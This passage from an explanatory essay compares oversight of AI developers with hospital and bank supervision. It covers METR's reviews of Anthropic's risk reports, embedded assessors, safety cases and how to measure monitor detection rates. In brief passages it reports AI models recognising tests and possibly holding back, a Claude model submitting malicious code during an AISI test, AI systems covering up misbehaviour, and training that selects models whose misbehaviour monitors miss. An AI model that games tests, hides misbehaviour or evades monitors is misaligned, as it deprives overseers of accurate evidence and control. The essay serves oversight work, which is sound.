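This gives estimates of 80 × 10 ÷ 8 = 100 before and 40 × 9 ÷ 4 = 90 after. With so few reports, the fall from eight in ten to four in nine could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would have to collect reports for many months. The estimate will also be too low if outsiders and the monitor tend to miss the same subtle harms.

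A regulator can give suppliers less reason to suppress alerts by scoring them on both the number of alerts and the share of planted cases they catch. Suppressing alerts and preventing harm both improve the alert count, but only suppression lowers the share of planted cases caught.

Outside testers have already examined monitors at two AI companies. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in a test published in March 2026. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research conducted a similar test at OpenAI, published in October. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. These findings help the companies repair their monitors, but they do not give a regulator a detection rate to compare from year to year.

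### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced this access for six METR staff in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

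OpenAI has already arranged external tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Such tests measure a model, but an assessor inside the company may be able to see how staff train the model and handle incidents.

The terms differ in how much the company controls:

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Who can redact | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
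| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment report | Anthropic, which supplied only its internal report | Anthropic, any part | Anthropic, which had a veto |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic, which could refuse requests | Anthropic, any non-public information | METR, apart from redactions |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic, which grants employee-like access | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR; Anthropic has no veto |
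| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, confidential information | The assessors; OpenAI can request delays |
| Safety cases | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Keeping monitor verdicts out of training | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

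METR clearly has less authority than a bank supervisor. A bank cannot refuse supervision, and its supervisor can order it to hold more capital. METR cannot fine companies, so a company that misleads it mainly risks embarrassment, which may not be enough to meet the deterrence condition for audits. METR may be able to hire more staff, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it also needs to use AI companies' models for its work, and the companies have supplied it with access and tokens.

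METR's record is better than Gyges's argument about independence would suggest, because it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The practice began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's researchers judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with METR's review. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

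In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the equivalent risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It based this judgment partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

Its May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged Anthropic's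 support for the conclusion inadequate.

The missing answer is a small error, but a reader of the summary could not have found it. An outsider has to see the individual responses to check how a company counted them.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions.

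### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

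The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

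METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public wording was accurate for the central estimate, so this was not falsification. A company with a threshold at two has a reason to present 1.97 as "not yet", just as a bank with four exceptions has a reason to avoid a fifth. Nothing published shows that this was Anthropic's motive, and Anthropic gave METR the franker version. But the public report gave readers a firmer answer than the company had.

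METR also made its own estimate, using unreleased models' test scores, training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, for which the company chooses most of the tests. The index score had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had other evidence, but readers cannot weigh much of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

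Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a serious concern because publishing a faster research method might increase the risk under discussion. But a company could use the same argument to withhold much of the evidence that a verdict depends on.

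Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### Safety cases

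A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form, with eight numbered claims.

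An outsider can use this structure to see how much depends on each claim. The third claim is that severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. The sixth is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent. The remaining risk is:

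5% × 40% = 2%

The third claim rests partly on tests of the model's alignment, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, and the true chance of hidden misalignment is 20 per cent, the risk rises to 8 per cent even though every test result is accurate.

A safety case shares a weakness with a bank's internal risk model, because the company builds the argument and supplies most of the evidence. A reviewer's approval does not remove the company's advantage, as the German loan data showed.

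Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that reviewers can verify much yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Six weeks later, METR's acceleration study fell well short of this transparency because of its redactions.

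Comparing companies would also help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Like bank supervisors' common list of borrowers, repeated assessments of several companies could expose an outlier but not an error they all share.

### Keeping monitor verdicts out of training

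Google's training accident showed why a monitor's verdicts should not be used in training, but outsiders can hardly tell from a model's behaviour whether a company follows this rule. They need to see how the company calculated rewards during training. Companies may also break the rule by mistake. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* contains a guide to the August report, which includes a section on written reasoning exposed to "grading pressure quite a lot".

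Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page calls for outside assessments of training runs. Amodei's commitment also covers training pipelines, so METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to check them. OpenAI's assessors can do the same only if the scope each has agreed to allows it.

A monitor's verdicts can influence training even when they are kept out of the reward calculation. If engineers adjust the training and keep whichever version sets off the fewest alerts, they may select a model whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. A developer could guard against this by keeping a second monitor in reserve and never using its verdicts to train or choose a model. Suppose that in the earlier example this monitor catches 70 per cent of harmful cases throughout. As harmful cases fell from 100 to 90, its count would fall only from 70 to 63, while the main monitor's fell from 80 to 40. The difference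 would reveal that the main monitor was missing a larger share of the harmful cases. But the developer loses this check once it uses the reserve monitor's verdicts to fix the model.

### How far health care and banking are a guide

AI companies replace their models much faster than hospitals change their patients or banks change their loans. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks later, which is fast compared with Medicare's 2026 audits of 2020 payments. But by then a company could already be using a newer model internally, and it may never release that model. An assessment tied to public launches would miss it.

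Serious harm may also happen too rarely to test predictions of it. Data on thousands of company loans showed that German banks had underestimated defaults, but a developer that estimates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe may have no comparable cases to check the estimate against.

A model can also respond to the test itself. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have been less inclined to attack, or they may have held back because they recognised the test. A hospital may also prepare for an inspection, but preparing cannot change its patients' death rates over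 the previous year.

Still, the institute could rerun the scenario, which no regulator can do with a hospital admission. Auditors of AI systems can repeat a test hundreds of times, change one detail and compare the results. They can also run an old monitor on new records. In the example of the million interactions, the original monitor would flag about 72 of the 90 remaining harmful cases if the supplier had only raised the threshold or changed the monitor. If it flagged only about 40, the harmful answers themselves must have become harder to detect.

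This requires complete logs, which AI systems can produce far more easily than hospitals can, because software can record every message and action while doctors leave things out of a chart. The log is useful only if it covers every system and nobody can alter it. Mowshowitz's guide also has a section on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources at Anthropic, and METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A hospital that buys an AI system should therefore keep its own copy of the logs, where neither the supplier nor the system can change them.
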